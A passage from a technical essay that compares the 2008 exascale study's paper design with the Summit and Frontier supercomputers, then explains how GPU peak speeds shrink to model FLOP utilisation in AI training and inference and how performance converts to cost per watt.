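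The group limited the largest machine to 500 cabinets and 20 megawatts for its computing equipment, and largely ignored cost. The machine had to exceed 1 exaFLOP/s on HPL, but the thousandfold goal also covered bandwidth and, for some uses, memory.

### Scaling up existing machines

The group began by extrapolating two kinds of existing supercomputer. One used commercial microprocessors, and its projected performance depended heavily on how the energy needed to move data would change. A 20-megawatt machine of 2015 would peak at about 20 petaFLOP/s if that energy fell as fast as the chips sped up, but at about 1 petaFLOP/s if the energy per bit stayed constant. The processors are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the power used by memory and the network.

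The other extrapolation started from IBM's Blue Gene. It came closer to the goal but would not reach 1 exaFLOP/s until after 2020.

### From one arithmetic unit to 583 cabinets

The group then designed a machine from scratch, assuming the 32-nanometre chips it expected in 2013. In *Exascale Computing*, Kogge (2009) credits most of this design to Bill Dally, the Stanford computer architect whose figures DeBenedictis had used for his microprocessor penalty.

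The starting point was an existing FP64 unit that used 100 picojoules per operation at 90 nanometres and 1.1 volts. Capacitance shrinks in line with feature size, so with the usual square of the voltage, the energy per operation at 32 nanometres and 0.6 volts is

100 × (32/90) × (0.6/1.1)² ≈ 10.6 picojoules.

The industry's roadmap expected 0.9 volts. The designers chose 0.6, which reduced energy use but slowed the clock from 2.8 to 1.5 gigahertz. They estimated that the lower voltage cut energy by nearly a factor of three, from 29 picojoules to 10.6. But they calculated the 29 by scaling energy in proportion to voltage, when it should scale with the square of voltage. Using the square gives 24 picojoules at 0.9 volts and a saving of a factor of 2.2. The error does not affect the design, which uses only the 10.6 picojoule figure.

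Arithmetic alone would take 10.6 picojoules per operation, or 10.6 megawatts at 1 exaFLOP/s, which is half the power limit. Each operation also needs 5.5 picojoules to read and write registers, the small stores beside the arithmetic unit, and 3.6 to access a nearby data memory. Fetching an instruction takes about 15 picojoules, so the designers had four arithmetic units share each instruction, which cuts this to 3.6 picojoules per operation. The total is 23.3 picojoules per operation, or 23 megawatts for the machine, which exceeds the limit even without counting the energy to move data out of the cores.

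| Level | Contents | Peak speed | Power | GigaFLOP/s per watt (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | One FP64 unit | 1.5 gigaFLOP/s | 16 mW | 94 |
| Core | 4 units, registers, small memories | 6 gigaFLOP/s | 141 mW | 43 |
| Processor chip | 742 cores, shared memory, links | 4.5 teraFLOP/s | 214 W | 21 |
| Node | 1 processor chip, 16 memory chips | 4.5 teraFLOP/s | 230 W | 19 |
| Group | 12 nodes, 12 network routers | 54 teraFLOP/s | 3.5 kW | 15 |
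| Cabinet | 32 groups (384 nodes), disks | 1.7 petaFLOP/s | 116 kW | 14.7 |
| System | 583 cabinets | 1 exaFLOP/s | 67.7 MW | 14.7 |

Each chip has 742 × 4 = 2,968 arithmetic units running at 1.5 gigahertz, which gives 4.45 teraFLOP/s if each unit finishes one operation per cycle. At that rate, the whole machine, with 384 nodes in each of 583 cabinets, would reach 997 petaFLOP/s.

The designers limited each chip's active circuits to 150 watts, which allowed fewer cores than the silicon had room for. Leakage raised the chip's total power to 214 watts. The power budget also limited how fast the chip could get data. At full speed, the chip could read one number from its memory chips for every 50 operations, and one from elsewhere in the machine for every 164.

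The efficiency drops from 94 gigaFLOP/s per watt for the bare arithmetic unit to 14.7 for the complete system, a factor of 6.4. On DeBenedictis's chart, the corresponding factor for microprocessors is 333. Dally and his colleagues used very simple cores, shared instructions and kept data close to the arithmetic units, which removed most of the overhead that DeBenedictis had assumed.

Even so, arithmetic uses only 17% of the system's power. Storing and retrieving data uses 31%, moving it uses 27%, and leakage accounts for the remaining 25%. Most of the storage power goes to registers and small memories inside the cores, so the processor chips still draw about 71% of the total. Routers and their links use about 21%, and memory chips and disks use the remaining 8% or so. Moving data between cabinets takes almost as much power as the arithmetic.

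The design needed 583 cabinets, exceeding DARPA's limit of 500, and more than three times the permitted power. Scaled down to DARPA's limit of 20 megawatts, it has 177 cabinets and peaks at 303 petaFLOP/s. That peak is the group's estimate of achievable performance within the power limit, assuming 2013 technology.

### Losses missing from the sum

The group called its power estimate a "best-case" scenario and listed what it had left out. The design has no error correction in memory, which would add about 12% to the power for storing and transferring data there. The estimate also excludes the power for distributing the clock signal, decoding instructions, calculating memory addresses and checking whether a cache holds the right data. In Blue Gene/L, the clock network took 9% of the processor chip's power.

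The estimate also excludes cooling and power supplies. The group thought these might raise a cabinet's consumption from 116 to about 200 kilowatts, which would bring the total for 583 cabinets to 117 megawatts.

The design's boldest assumption is that memory chips would use 3 picojoules to deliver one bit. Commodity chips of the time used about 60, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. At 60 picojoules per bit, the memory chips in each node would draw about 340 watts instead of 17, and the system would need about 140 megawatts. The group warned that manufacturers of such a cheap commodity would not make the change on their own. The assumption held up fairly well over a longer period, since Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules per bit for present-day external memory.

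### Summit and Frontier as tests

In 2022, Kogge and Dally compared their design with real machines, mainly Summit and Frontier, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Dally had moved to Nvidia by then. The figures below come from the 2008 report, Kogge and Dally's *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (2022), and Geist's *A Decade of Design To Reach Exascale for ModSim* (2022).

| | 2008 design | Summit (2018) | Frontier (2022) |
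|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cabinets | 583 | 256 | 74 |
| Nodes | 223,872 | 4,608 | 9,408 |
| Peak speed, petaFLOP/s | 997 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Power, MW | 67.7 | 9.8 (HPL) | 21.1 (HPL) |
| GigaFLOP/s per watt | 14.7 (peak) | 14.7 (HPL) | 52.2 (HPL) |
| Memory, petabytes | 3.6 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| Bytes of memory per FLOP/s of peak | 0.0036 | 0.014 | 0.0046 |

Frontier ran HPL at 1.102 exaFLOP/s in May 2022, seven years after DARPA's date and four years after the date Kogge and Dally extrapolated from the earlier trend in HPL speeds. Two Chinese machines may have passed 1 exaFLOP/s first. The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier* (2022) reports rumours that both had done so, but their owners had not formally submitted HPL results.

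The group told DARPA that nobody could build a 20-megawatt exascale machine by 2015, so the error in the date was not the group's. In 2009 Kogge predicted that evolutionary designs would reach exascale "at best 2020ish" and with limited memory, and he was close on both. But he had in mind machines descended from commercial microprocessors or Blue Gene, whereas Frontier gets most of its speed from graphics processors. The US Department of Energy was more optimistic. Its *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* records a December 2009 workshop on the barriers to building exascale computers by 2018.

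The paper design's efficiency forecast was about three years too early. Kogge and Dally point out that a machine 6.7 times the size of Summit would have delivered about 1 exaFLOP/s at about 67 megawatts, almost exactly what they had designed a decade before. They now give the design's efficiency as 14.9 gigaFLOP/s per watt, slightly above the 14.7 in the original report. The design's figure is based on peak performance and Summit's on a measured HPL result, so Summit was somewhat more efficient on a like-for-like basis.

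This result could be reversed by a difference in how operations are counted. The arithmetic units perform fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third. TOP500 counts each of these as two operations when calculating peak performance, but the 2008 report explicitly defines it as one. If that definition is taken literally, the design's peak nearly doubles to 2 exaFLOP/s by TOP500's count. Reading the third number from the registers would raise the power by only a few per cent. The design's efficiency would then be about 28 gigaFLOP/s per watt, which Frontier beat comfortably but Summit did not approach. Kogge and Dally compare the figures without this adjustment.

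Frontier's 52.2 gigaFLOP/s per watt means 19.1 megawatts per exaFLOP/s, just inside DARPA's goal. This result does not refute the group's figure of 303 petaFLOP/s for 20 megawatts, because Frontier used much later chips. Extrapolation was less accurate than design here. Even the optimistic microprocessor forecast gave 1.9 gigaFLOP/s per watt for 2018, an eighth of Summit's figure. The forecast was too low because it scaled up familiar circuit boards, and the industry changed the components on them.

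### Memory and bandwidth

Memory fell far short of the thousandfold goal. Oak Ridge's Jaguar of 2009 had a peak speed of 2.3 petaFLOP/s and 0.3 petabytes of memory. Frontier has about 870 times the speed but only about 31 times the memory. Kogge and Dally compare Frontier with Roadrunner, the first petascale machine, and call the increases in memory, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth "miserable". Since 2008, the memory capacity of leading machines has fallen more than tenfold relative to their speed, and their memory bandwidth has fallen more than threefold relative to speed.

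The 2008 group had expected this. It estimated that an exascale machine would need about 10 petabytes of memory to run HPL in a reasonable time, and about 100 to handle the same range of problems that petascale machines would. Its design had 3.6 petabytes, and Frontier has 9.2. Both have little memory for their speed, and the ratio is almost the same.

The group used a weather model called WRF as an example. Its largest run at the time reached about 20% of peak performance. The paper design would have 1,000 times the arithmetic speed per node but only 100 times the memory bandwidth, and the group thought WRF's efficiency could fall to 2%. The group still expected the machine to run a problem ten times as large 100 times as fast, and counted that as a thousandfold gain. If communication slowed as the machine grew, the gain would be about 250-fold.

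Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier achieved exascale for programs dominated by arithmetic but not for those limited by memory or bandwidth. Frontier's HPCG score, about 1% of its HPL speed, supports their conclusion.

### What the group got right and missed

Kogge and Dally credit their group with predicting that designers would stay with CMOS, that clock rates would stay flat, and that machines would use many simple cores with stacked memory. They say it also correctly predicted that moving data would dominate energy use and that programs would have to keep nearly a billion operations going at once. The group also chose the right network layout, a dragonfly, in which any two cabinets are only a few routers apart.

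Their list of misses has seven entries:

- Machines combined ordinary processors with graphics processors.
- One instruction came to control far more than four arithmetic units.
- Stacked memory used more connections, each running more slowly, than the group expected.
- Machine learning created a demand for short number formats.
- Engineers found ways to cool 500-watt chips.
- Hardware failures did not prevent exascale computing.
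- New programming models appeared.

The limits on cooling and core width probably mattered most, because they determined how many nodes the machine needed. With only 150 watts of active power per chip and four arithmetic units per core, the designers needed 223,872 processor chips and as many routers. Frontier has 37,632 graphics processors, each with a peak of about 53 teraFLOP/s, or twelve times the speed of the study's chip. Kogge and Dally attribute the design's switching overhead to its huge number of nodes. An error in one limit therefore affected other parts of the estimate, which weakens the claim that errors in a bottom-up estimate stay small.

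The same choice produced much of the group's pessimism about failures. It expected each processor and router chip to fail at a rate of 1,000 times per billion hours. With disks, software and everything else included, it expected an interruption every 35 to 39 minutes. At the slowest rate considered, saving the machine's memory to disk often enough to recover would leave it available only 52% to 77% of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, one of Frontier's roughly 47,000 main processors would fail about every 21 hours, compared with one processor or router every 2.2 hours in the paper design. Geist gives Frontier's target as six hours between failures, from any cause, that interrupt a program.

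The arithmetic itself contributed little to the improvement. Kogge and Dally put the energy of an FP64 unit at about 10 picojoules in 2022, almost the same as the 10.6 in the paper design, because supply voltages stopped falling before they reached the 0.6 volts the designers had assumed. Total energy per operation still fell from 68 picojoules in the design to 19 in Frontier. Counting a fused multiply-add as two operations changes these numbers, but most of the saving still comes from outside the arithmetic, as in the comparison of Kairos with DeBenedictis's estimate.

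### How Oak Ridge overcame the obstacles

Al Geist, chief technology officer of the computing facility that runs Frontier, attributes the gain in efficiency largely to graphics processors and to government investment in better chips. He compares four Oak Ridge machines by the power they would need for 1 exaFLOP/s of peak speed. Jaguar would have needed 3,043 megawatts, Titan (2012) 330, Summit 65 and Frontier 14.5. The largest improvement, a factor of nine, came with Titan, the laboratory's first supercomputer to use graphics processors.

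The Department of Energy spent more than $300 million over eight years on research at six companies, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. The companies had to cut power to 20 megawatts per exaFLOP/s and make their chips more reliable. Geist says the networks and system software also got better at running after a component failed. Frontier's nodes have their own permanent storage, so a program can save its state in seconds instead of minutes and loses less time to each failure.

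Geist says the graphics processors hide most of the parallelism. Each handles between 1,000 and 10,000 operations at once, so programmers can divide their work among thousands of processors without managing a billion separate tasks. To improve data movement, Frontier has stacked memory attached directly to the graphics processors, which raised bandwidth about tenfold. Geist writes in his slides that Frontier "kicks the can down the road", and he doesn't claim that the stacked memory solved the problem.

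He told the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility that exascale had needed no special architectures or new programming paradigms, only "very incremental steps". His remark about programming conflicts with Kogge and Dally's list, perhaps because he and they disagree about what counts as new. It also understates how much the research programme changed. The 2008 group had said that ordinary commercial development would not be enough, and according to *Frontier*, a paper on the machine's architecture, the group's report informed the department's strategy. Some of the group's pessimistic forecasts may therefore have proved wrong partly because the department acted on the report.

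Geist also overstates the power the study's design needed, which makes the achievement look larger than it was. He recalls a stripped-down 2015 design that needed more than 150 megawatts, but the published design needed 67.7 megawatts. Kogge recalls, on the same Oak Ridge site, that the best forecast for 2015 was "over three times the goal", which matches the report.

### The next factor of a thousand

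Exascale came 14 years after petascale, and another 14 years would put zettascale (1,000 exaFLOP/s) in 2036. Kogge and Dally think running HPL at that speed will not be feasible. They expect the energy per FP64 operation to fall from 10 picojoules to 2 or 3, so the arithmetic alone would take 2 to 3 gigawatts at 10²¹ operations per second. If the ratio of total energy to arithmetic energy were the same as Frontier's, the whole machine would need about 4 to 6 gigawatts. At the efficiency of Kairos, it would need 13.6 gigawatts.

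Their forecast relies on transistors becoming smaller while wires barely shrink. They think stacking circuits in layers might increase density eightfold, but expect it to save little energy. They are more hopeful about a thousandfold gain on particular applications from short number formats, specialised circuits and memory that fetches only the data a program needs. One bioinformatics accelerator had already achieved a 15,000-fold gain.

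Intel made a far more optimistic forecast in 2021. Its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, spoke of "Zettascale in 2027" and a thousandfold gain in five years, as quoted in AnandTech's *Bringing Geek Back*. The company's plan, published in ISC High Performance's *Intel Lays Out Path to Zettascale*, gave it until 2028 to reach zettascale.

Raja Koduri, who ran Intel's accelerated computing group, wrote out the arithmetic on a notepad in a bar, and ServeTheHome's *Raja's Chip Notes Lay Out Intel's Path to Zettascale* published a photograph. He started from the expected peak of Aurora, the exascale machine Intel was helping to build:

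2 exaFLOP/s × 16 (architecture) × 2 (power and cooling) × 3 (data movement) × 5 (manufacturing process) = 960 exaFLOP/s.

Koduri assumed that the machine would draw about as much power as Aurora. ServeTheHome describes the goal as an FP64 zettaFLOP/s in about 50 megawatts, which is 0.05 picojoules per operation. Kogge and Dally's forecast of the energy for the arithmetic alone is 40 to 60 times higher. Dally works for a competitor of Intel, but the physical estimates raise the same doubt. Intel proposed to reach 20 teraFLOP/s per watt in about six years, slightly above the 18 that Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for ordinary CMOS transistors implies for FP64.

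The individual factors could also count the same saving twice. With power held constant, each one has to reduce the energy per operation, and a saving from lower voltage could easily be counted under both cooling and manufacturing. Aurora uses about 38 picojoules per operation on HPL. If its arithmetic takes 10 of those, removing every other use of energy would give less than a fourfold gain, compared with the 48-fold gain that architecture and data movement are supposed to contribute together. Even if the 10 picojoules cover both a multiplication and an addition, the gain would be less than eightfold.

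Koduri acknowledged the risks, and ServeTheHome reported that some of the necessary technology had not yet been invented. LineShine, the fastest machine listed today, would have to run HPL about 455 times as fast to reach 1 zettaFLOP/s, so Intel's forecast for 2027 is almost certainly wrong.

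## From peak speed to useful AI work

AI developers mostly use chips to multiply large matrices of low-precision numbers, and they get far less than the advertised peak speed. Anyone estimating how much computing an AI project has must therefore reduce that peak by a series of factors, much as DeBenedictis did with the Landauer limit. These factors are far smaller than his. For Nvidia's H100, the highest advertised 16-bit speed is about five times the useful speed in a large training run. The factors are also better founded, because engineers can measure nearly every step.

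### Zeros in the headline figure

The easiest loss to miss is that Nvidia's headline speeds are double the peak speed available for most training. Recent accelerators can skip half the multiplications when two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero, and the headline speeds assume this skipping. Developers rarely train models this way, so the "dense" speed, which assumes no skipping, is the one to use.

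A footnote in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* halves Nvidia's published sparse figures for the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. This gives dense speeds of 989 teraFLOP/s in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. The FP8 figure is easy to misread because 1,979 is also the sparse FP16 figure. Newer products need the same correction. According to *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), Nvidia specifies 360 petaFLOP/s in FP16 for a cabinet of 72 GB200 graphics processors (GPUs), which is 5,000 teraFLOP/s each, or 2,500 dense. The FP16 speeds also apply to BF16, a 16-bit format that developers often prefer for training because it covers a wider range of values.

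### Power and clock rate

A theoretical peak also assumes that the chip runs at its top clock rate. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, a guide to its performance tools, warns that this "may not be realistic for all workloads". Multiplying matrices at full speed draws so much power that the chip has to slow its clock to stay within its power limit.

*Posts by Ben Sander*, a page of summaries on AMD's engineering blog, distinguishes a chip's peak speed from its "max-achievable FLOPs", the highest speed it sustains at any of the matrix sizes engineers try. In February 2025 AMD published this figure for its MI300X and MI325X in three number formats, along with the median clock rate during each test. According to Sander, the gap between peak and achievable speed has widened as vendors have optimised chips for machine learning. However, the measure favours the chip because the best matrix size is picked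 after the test. In October 2026 AMD added a third measure, "typical attained FLOPs", which averages over a set of sizes chosen beforehand.

Other engineers have measured how close a single matrix multiplication can get to the peak.

| Chip | Format | Best measured share of dense peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GH200 | FP64 | 99% | *GPU-Portable Real-Space Density Functional Theory Implementation on Unified-Memory Architectures* (2025) |
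| AMD MI300A | FP64 | 86% | Same |
| Nvidia H100 | BF16 | 80% | *Deep Ignorance* (2025) |
| AMD MI300A | FP16 | 58% | *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) |
| AMD MI300A | FP8 | 55% | Same |

AMD rates the MI300A's peak at 981 teraFLOP/s in FP16 and 1,961 in FP8, but the measured maxima were 565 and 1,080. The same chip gets much closer to its peak in FP64. With shorter number formats, designers can fit more arithmetic onto a chip than it can power or supply with data, so peak ratings overstate achievable speed more for AI work than for scientific work. Even the FP64 results are best cases, since both chips lost about 20 teraFLOP/s when the matrix dimensions were one above or below a power of two.

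A result in the MI300A study suggests how much power affects a chip's speed. On the older MI250X, a benchmark program accidentally multiplied matrices of zeros and ran 5% faster than the chip's measured maximum. This was probably because circuits use little power when their inputs never change, so the clock can stay high.

Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, broke down the gap between peak and actual speed for eight MI300Xs training an 8-billion-parameter language model. Aga works at AMD. They start from the time an operation would take at peak speed and multiply it by four measured factors:

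- padding, where the chip does more arithmetic than the problem needs;
- matrix units that stand idle while the operation runs;
- competition with communication that runs at the same time;
- a clock rate below the maximum.

This derating chain was worked out from an existing machine. The largest loss came from the clock rate, especially for matrix multiplication. Kurzynski and colleagues calculate this loss as what remains after dividing out the competition factor. They only approximate that factor, and an error in it would distort the result, but direct clock readings support their calculation. A newer version of the software that divides the model among the GPUs recovered a good part of the loss, raising the average clock rate by 20% to 25% at almost the same power. The researchers suspect that the new version uses memory more regularly, which leaves more power for arithmetic.

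### Memory and communication

Matrix multiplication took about 60% of the time in the main phases of that training run. Most of the rest went to attention, the step that relates each word to the others in the text, and to simpler operations such as rescaling a list of numbers. The simpler operations do so little arithmetic on each number they fetch that the chip mostly waits for memory.

The MI300X peaks at 1.3 petaFLOP/s and can read 5.3 terabytes per second from its memory, so it needs to do about 245 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Its successor, the MI355X, needs about 310, because AMD nearly doubled the peak but raised the memory bandwidth by only half. A program that does fewer than 310 operations per byte gets a smaller share of the peak on the MI355X than on the MI300X, even if it runs faster.

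Large models don't fit on one chip, so GPUs constantly exchange parameters and corrections to them. As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates losses of 10% to 15% from communication among 64 GPUs, and 15% to 25% from idle time when developers split a model into four stages that pass work along like an assembly line. Scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. GPUs can communicate and calculate at the same time, but the two compete for resources. For one of the largest multiplications that Kurzynski and colleagues tracked, the few GPUs with almost no overlapping communication finished 15% to 20% sooner than the median.

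These losses usually grow with the size of the cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on Nvidia B200s. When the developers went from 16 machines to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per GPU. To recover speed, they had to change how they divided the model among the GPUs.

AMD (2025) is more optimistic in a white paper on very large clusters. Its engineers measured a training run on 768 MI300Xs, then gave each GPU as little work as it would have in a bigger cluster and added the expected overheads. They estimated almost no loss up to 32,768 GPUs and a 10% loss at 65,536. For the MI355X, they used an internal model to project that going from 8,192 GPUs to nearly 100,000 would cut training from 22.8 days to 2.6. That is 8.8 times as fast with about 12 times as many chips, or 73% of the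 ideal speedup. This projection comes from a vendor's simulation, and the 73% doesn't include losses that the smaller cluster already has.

### Idle time and failures

Clusters also lose time when they restart after a failure or repeat work they had not saved. Engineers call the share of time that goes into lasting progress "goodput". Early in the Solar Open project, starting a job took more than eight hours because processes were blocking each other's access to the data. The developers of Trinity Large trained it on 2,048 new B300s and expected frequent failures. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), they kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished for three minutes.

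For much larger clusters there are only simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) assumes that each chip is interrupted once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has an interruption every 26 seconds. Goodput was 70% with the chips split into two semi-independent groups and 93% with sixteen, because the other groups can continue while one recovers. With 2.4 million chips, it ranged from 54% to 86%. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the failure rate is arbitrary and the test model had only 2 billion parameters. But the results suggest that an estimator can't apply a small cluster's goodput to a large one without knowing how the software handles failures.

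### Model FLOP utilisation

Developers summarise most of these losses in one number, model FLOP utilisation (MFU). It is the arithmetic that the model requires, as a share of what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens) / (time × chips × peak FLOP/s per chip).

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

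Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, is a well-documented example. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100 GPUs.

- The training takes 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.
- The cluster's dense peak is 16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
- At peak speed, training would take 2.34 million seconds, or 27 days.
- At 40% utilisation it takes about 68 days, and at 30% about 90.

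The ten-point difference in utilisation amounts to 22 days on the whole cluster, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours. Mistakenly using the sparse peak at 40% utilisation would give an estimate of 34 days.

If the MFU is an average over steps that ran normally, the estimate still has to allow for failures. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) does this by dividing the model's operations by MFU times goodput. With a goodput of 90%, the 68 days become 75. An MFU calculated from total elapsed time already includes the failures, so dividing by goodput would count them twice.

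The factor of six leaves out part of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* counts 57.9 billion operations per token for an 8-billion-parameter model reading 8,192 tokens at a time, 20% more than the simple formula gives. The difference is smaller for large models, about 8% for Llama 3 405B at the same text length. "Mixture-of-experts" models send each token through only a few of their many parts, so the parameter count should include only the parameters each token uses.

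Hardware FLOP utilisation is easily confused with model FLOP utilisation (MFU), but it counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If they recalculate all of them, the chips do eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, so a hardware utilisation of 40% corresponds to an MFU of 30%.

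The "GPU utilisation" shown in monitoring tools is far less informative than MFU, because it usually measures the share of time the chip was running any program, however slowly. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that it can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for memory still counts as busy. A data centre reporting 95% GPU utilisation may be running at a fifth of its peak speed.

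Even figures labelled MFU are not always comparable. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates MFU over the full step time for GPUs, but for Google's TPUs it counts only the time spent on the counted operations, which leaves out idle time. Developers may also score FP4 runs against the chip's BF16 peak. The result is a fair measure of speed, but it can in principle exceed 100%.

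### What training runs achieve

Published figures for three recent projects show how widely utilisation varies. The last column multiplies the MFU by the dense 16-bit peak.

| Training run | Chips | MFU | Useful teraFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | H100, up to 16,384 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | H100, 128 | 56% | 558 |
| Beam (2026) | B300 | 21% in steady running, 18% averaged over steps | 473 and 405 |

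*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses the Llama figures to convert operations into GPU-hours. Forecasters often assume similar figures, between about 30% and 50%, which is reasonable for large conventional models on H100s.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, uses a dense peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s for the B300, 2.3 times the H100's. Yet the average useful speed per chip was about the same as Meta got from H100s two years earlier. Multiplying the new peak by the old utilisation would have given a forecast of 900 teraFLOP/s, about twice the actual speed.

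Part of the reason is that Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token, so its chips store and move a lot of data for little arithmetic. Developers accept this because such models need fewer operations for the same quality, so a low MFU doesn't necessarily mean the chips are being wasted. Software for new chips also tends to be immature at first. The Trinity developers had to search through nightly builds of a software package to find one that worked well on their B300s, and the Solar Open developers ran into compatibility failures on B200s. Utilisation on the B300 will probably improve, but Beam alone isn't enough to estimate by how much.

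For the H100, the measurements are good enough to set out the whole derating in the same form as DeBenedictis's chart.

| Step | Divide by | Source of authority | TeraFLOP/s left per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised 16-bit speed with sparsity | start | Nvidia's specification | 1,979 |
| No zeros to skip | 2 | Definition of the dense peak | 989 |
| Best sustained matrix multiplication | 1.24 | Measurement | 794.5 |
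| Complete training run on 128 chips | 1.42 | Measurement (*Deep Ignorance*) | 558 |
| Much larger model on up to 16,384 chips | 1.41 | Meta's reported utilisation, taken as 40% | 396 |

The last factor reflects differences between the two models and their software as well as cluster size, so it doesn't measure communication losses alone. But no step relies solely on the estimator's judgement, and none exceeds a factor of two.

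### Why inference is different

Running a trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token because there is no backward pass. The model can process a user's prompt all at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it must write its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip reads every parameter in use from memory.

In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes and accounts for two operations, or one operation per byte. An MI300X needs 245 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so with a single user it can reach at most 0.4% of that peak. Serving 64 users together lets the chip read each parameter once and use it 64 times, which raises the limit to 26%. But the chip must also store and read a separate record of each user's conversation, and every user's answer slows down as the batch grows. On eight GPUs in 16-bit format,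 Beam generated 135 tokens per second for each user with 8 sessions running, and 36 tokens per second with 64 sessions.

Measured utilisation is correspondingly low. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports 0.096% utilisation for an audio model handling one request at a time on an H100. Software that continually adds new requests to the batch raised utilisation to 9.95%. A smaller model on the same system produced the most tokens per second but reached only 3.28% utilisation, because it did too little arithmetic relative to the amount of data it read.

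Beam's serving tests imply an even lower figure. When each user received 50 tokens per second, eight GPUs using a 16-bit format each produced 122 tokens per second. At two operations per token for each of the 23.4 billion active parameters, that is 5.7 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 0.25% of the B300's dense peak. This excludes attention and reading prompts, so the chips did more arithmetic than that, but writing the answers used almost none of their arithmetic capacity. With parameters in a 4-bit format on four GPUs, output rose to at least 457 tokens per second per GPU, partly because there was less data to read.

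Because extra arithmetic adds little time in this situation, developers can use more of it to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Beam's draft model proposes seven tokens at a time, and each pass yields an average of 4.4 tokens out of a possible eight. Nearly half of the large model's checking work is discarded, but it generates text 1.9 to 3 times as fast. Memory bandwidth is therefore a better starting point than peak FLOP/s for estimating inference capacity, though the estimate also needs assumptions about batch size and the speed users will accept.

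### Peak speed as a common measure

Because of gaps this large, some researchers argue against tracking AI computing by peak figures at all. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed gives an upper limit, most of which goes unused, and two owners of identical chips can get very different amounts of work from them. Better software also increases usable computing without new chips, and a trend line of peak speeds does not show this gain.

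Comparisons between different kinds of chip are harder still. Some accelerators keep the model in on-chip memory and have no external memory. Groq's processor can move 150 terabytes per second this way, but a chart of external memory bandwidth would show it as zero. Other designs use a more complex basic operation than matrix multiplication, so their FLOP/s figures aren't quite comparable. The proposed remedy is to model each architecture separately, with its own bottlenecks in design, manufacturing and deployment.

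That would be more accurate, but the data are often missing. Anyone can calculate a chip's peak speed from its specification sheet, whereas utilisation depends on the program and the cluster, and companies publish it for only a few runs. Regulators also need a measure that doesn't change with the owner's software. US export controls score a chip by multiplying its peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which gives the H100 the same score of about 15,800 in FP16 and FP8.

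For training, the error from using peak speed is tolerable. The runs above achieved 18% to 56% of peak, so assuming 32% for all of them would give an error of less than a factor of two. Future gains are also limited, because a developer already at 40% can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most. For inference, measured utilization ranges from about 0.1% to 10% of peak, and peak speed is a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve.

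## From performance to price

An AI developer with a fixed budget needs to know how many operations a dollar buys, but a physical limit gives only operations per joule. To convert one into the other, an estimator needs to know how much power comes with each dollar of hardware:

FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per watt × watts per dollar.

### How many watts a dollar buys

In 2005 DeBenedictis took the ratio of budget to logic power from Red Storm and kept it fixed, because he thought it depended on too many factors to calculate from first principles. The ratio is $50 per watt at the wall, or $133 per watt that reaches the logic.

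| System | Price | Power | Dollars per watt (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Storm (2005) | $100 million | 2 MW | 50 |
| Titan (2012) | $97 million | about 9 MW | 11 |
| El Capitan (2024) | $600 million | 29.7 MW | 20 |
| Model AI data centre (2026) | $38 billion, including buildings | 1.14 GW | 33 |

Titan's power is Geist's figure of 330 megawatts per exaFLOP/s multiplied by a peak speed of 27 petaFLOP/s. El Capitan's price is the contract value in the Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*, and its power figure comes from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The data centre is a model from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, with one gigawatt of computing equipment and 14% more power for cooling and other losses.

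El Capitan's price is uncertain. GeekWire reported that, under the contract, the price could change by more than $100 million depending on component costs. The Next Platform put the cost of building the machine at $500 million. A range of $500 million to $700 million gives $17 to $24 per watt, which is between a third and a half of what DeBenedictis assumed. Adjusting for general inflation since 2005 would make the difference larger.

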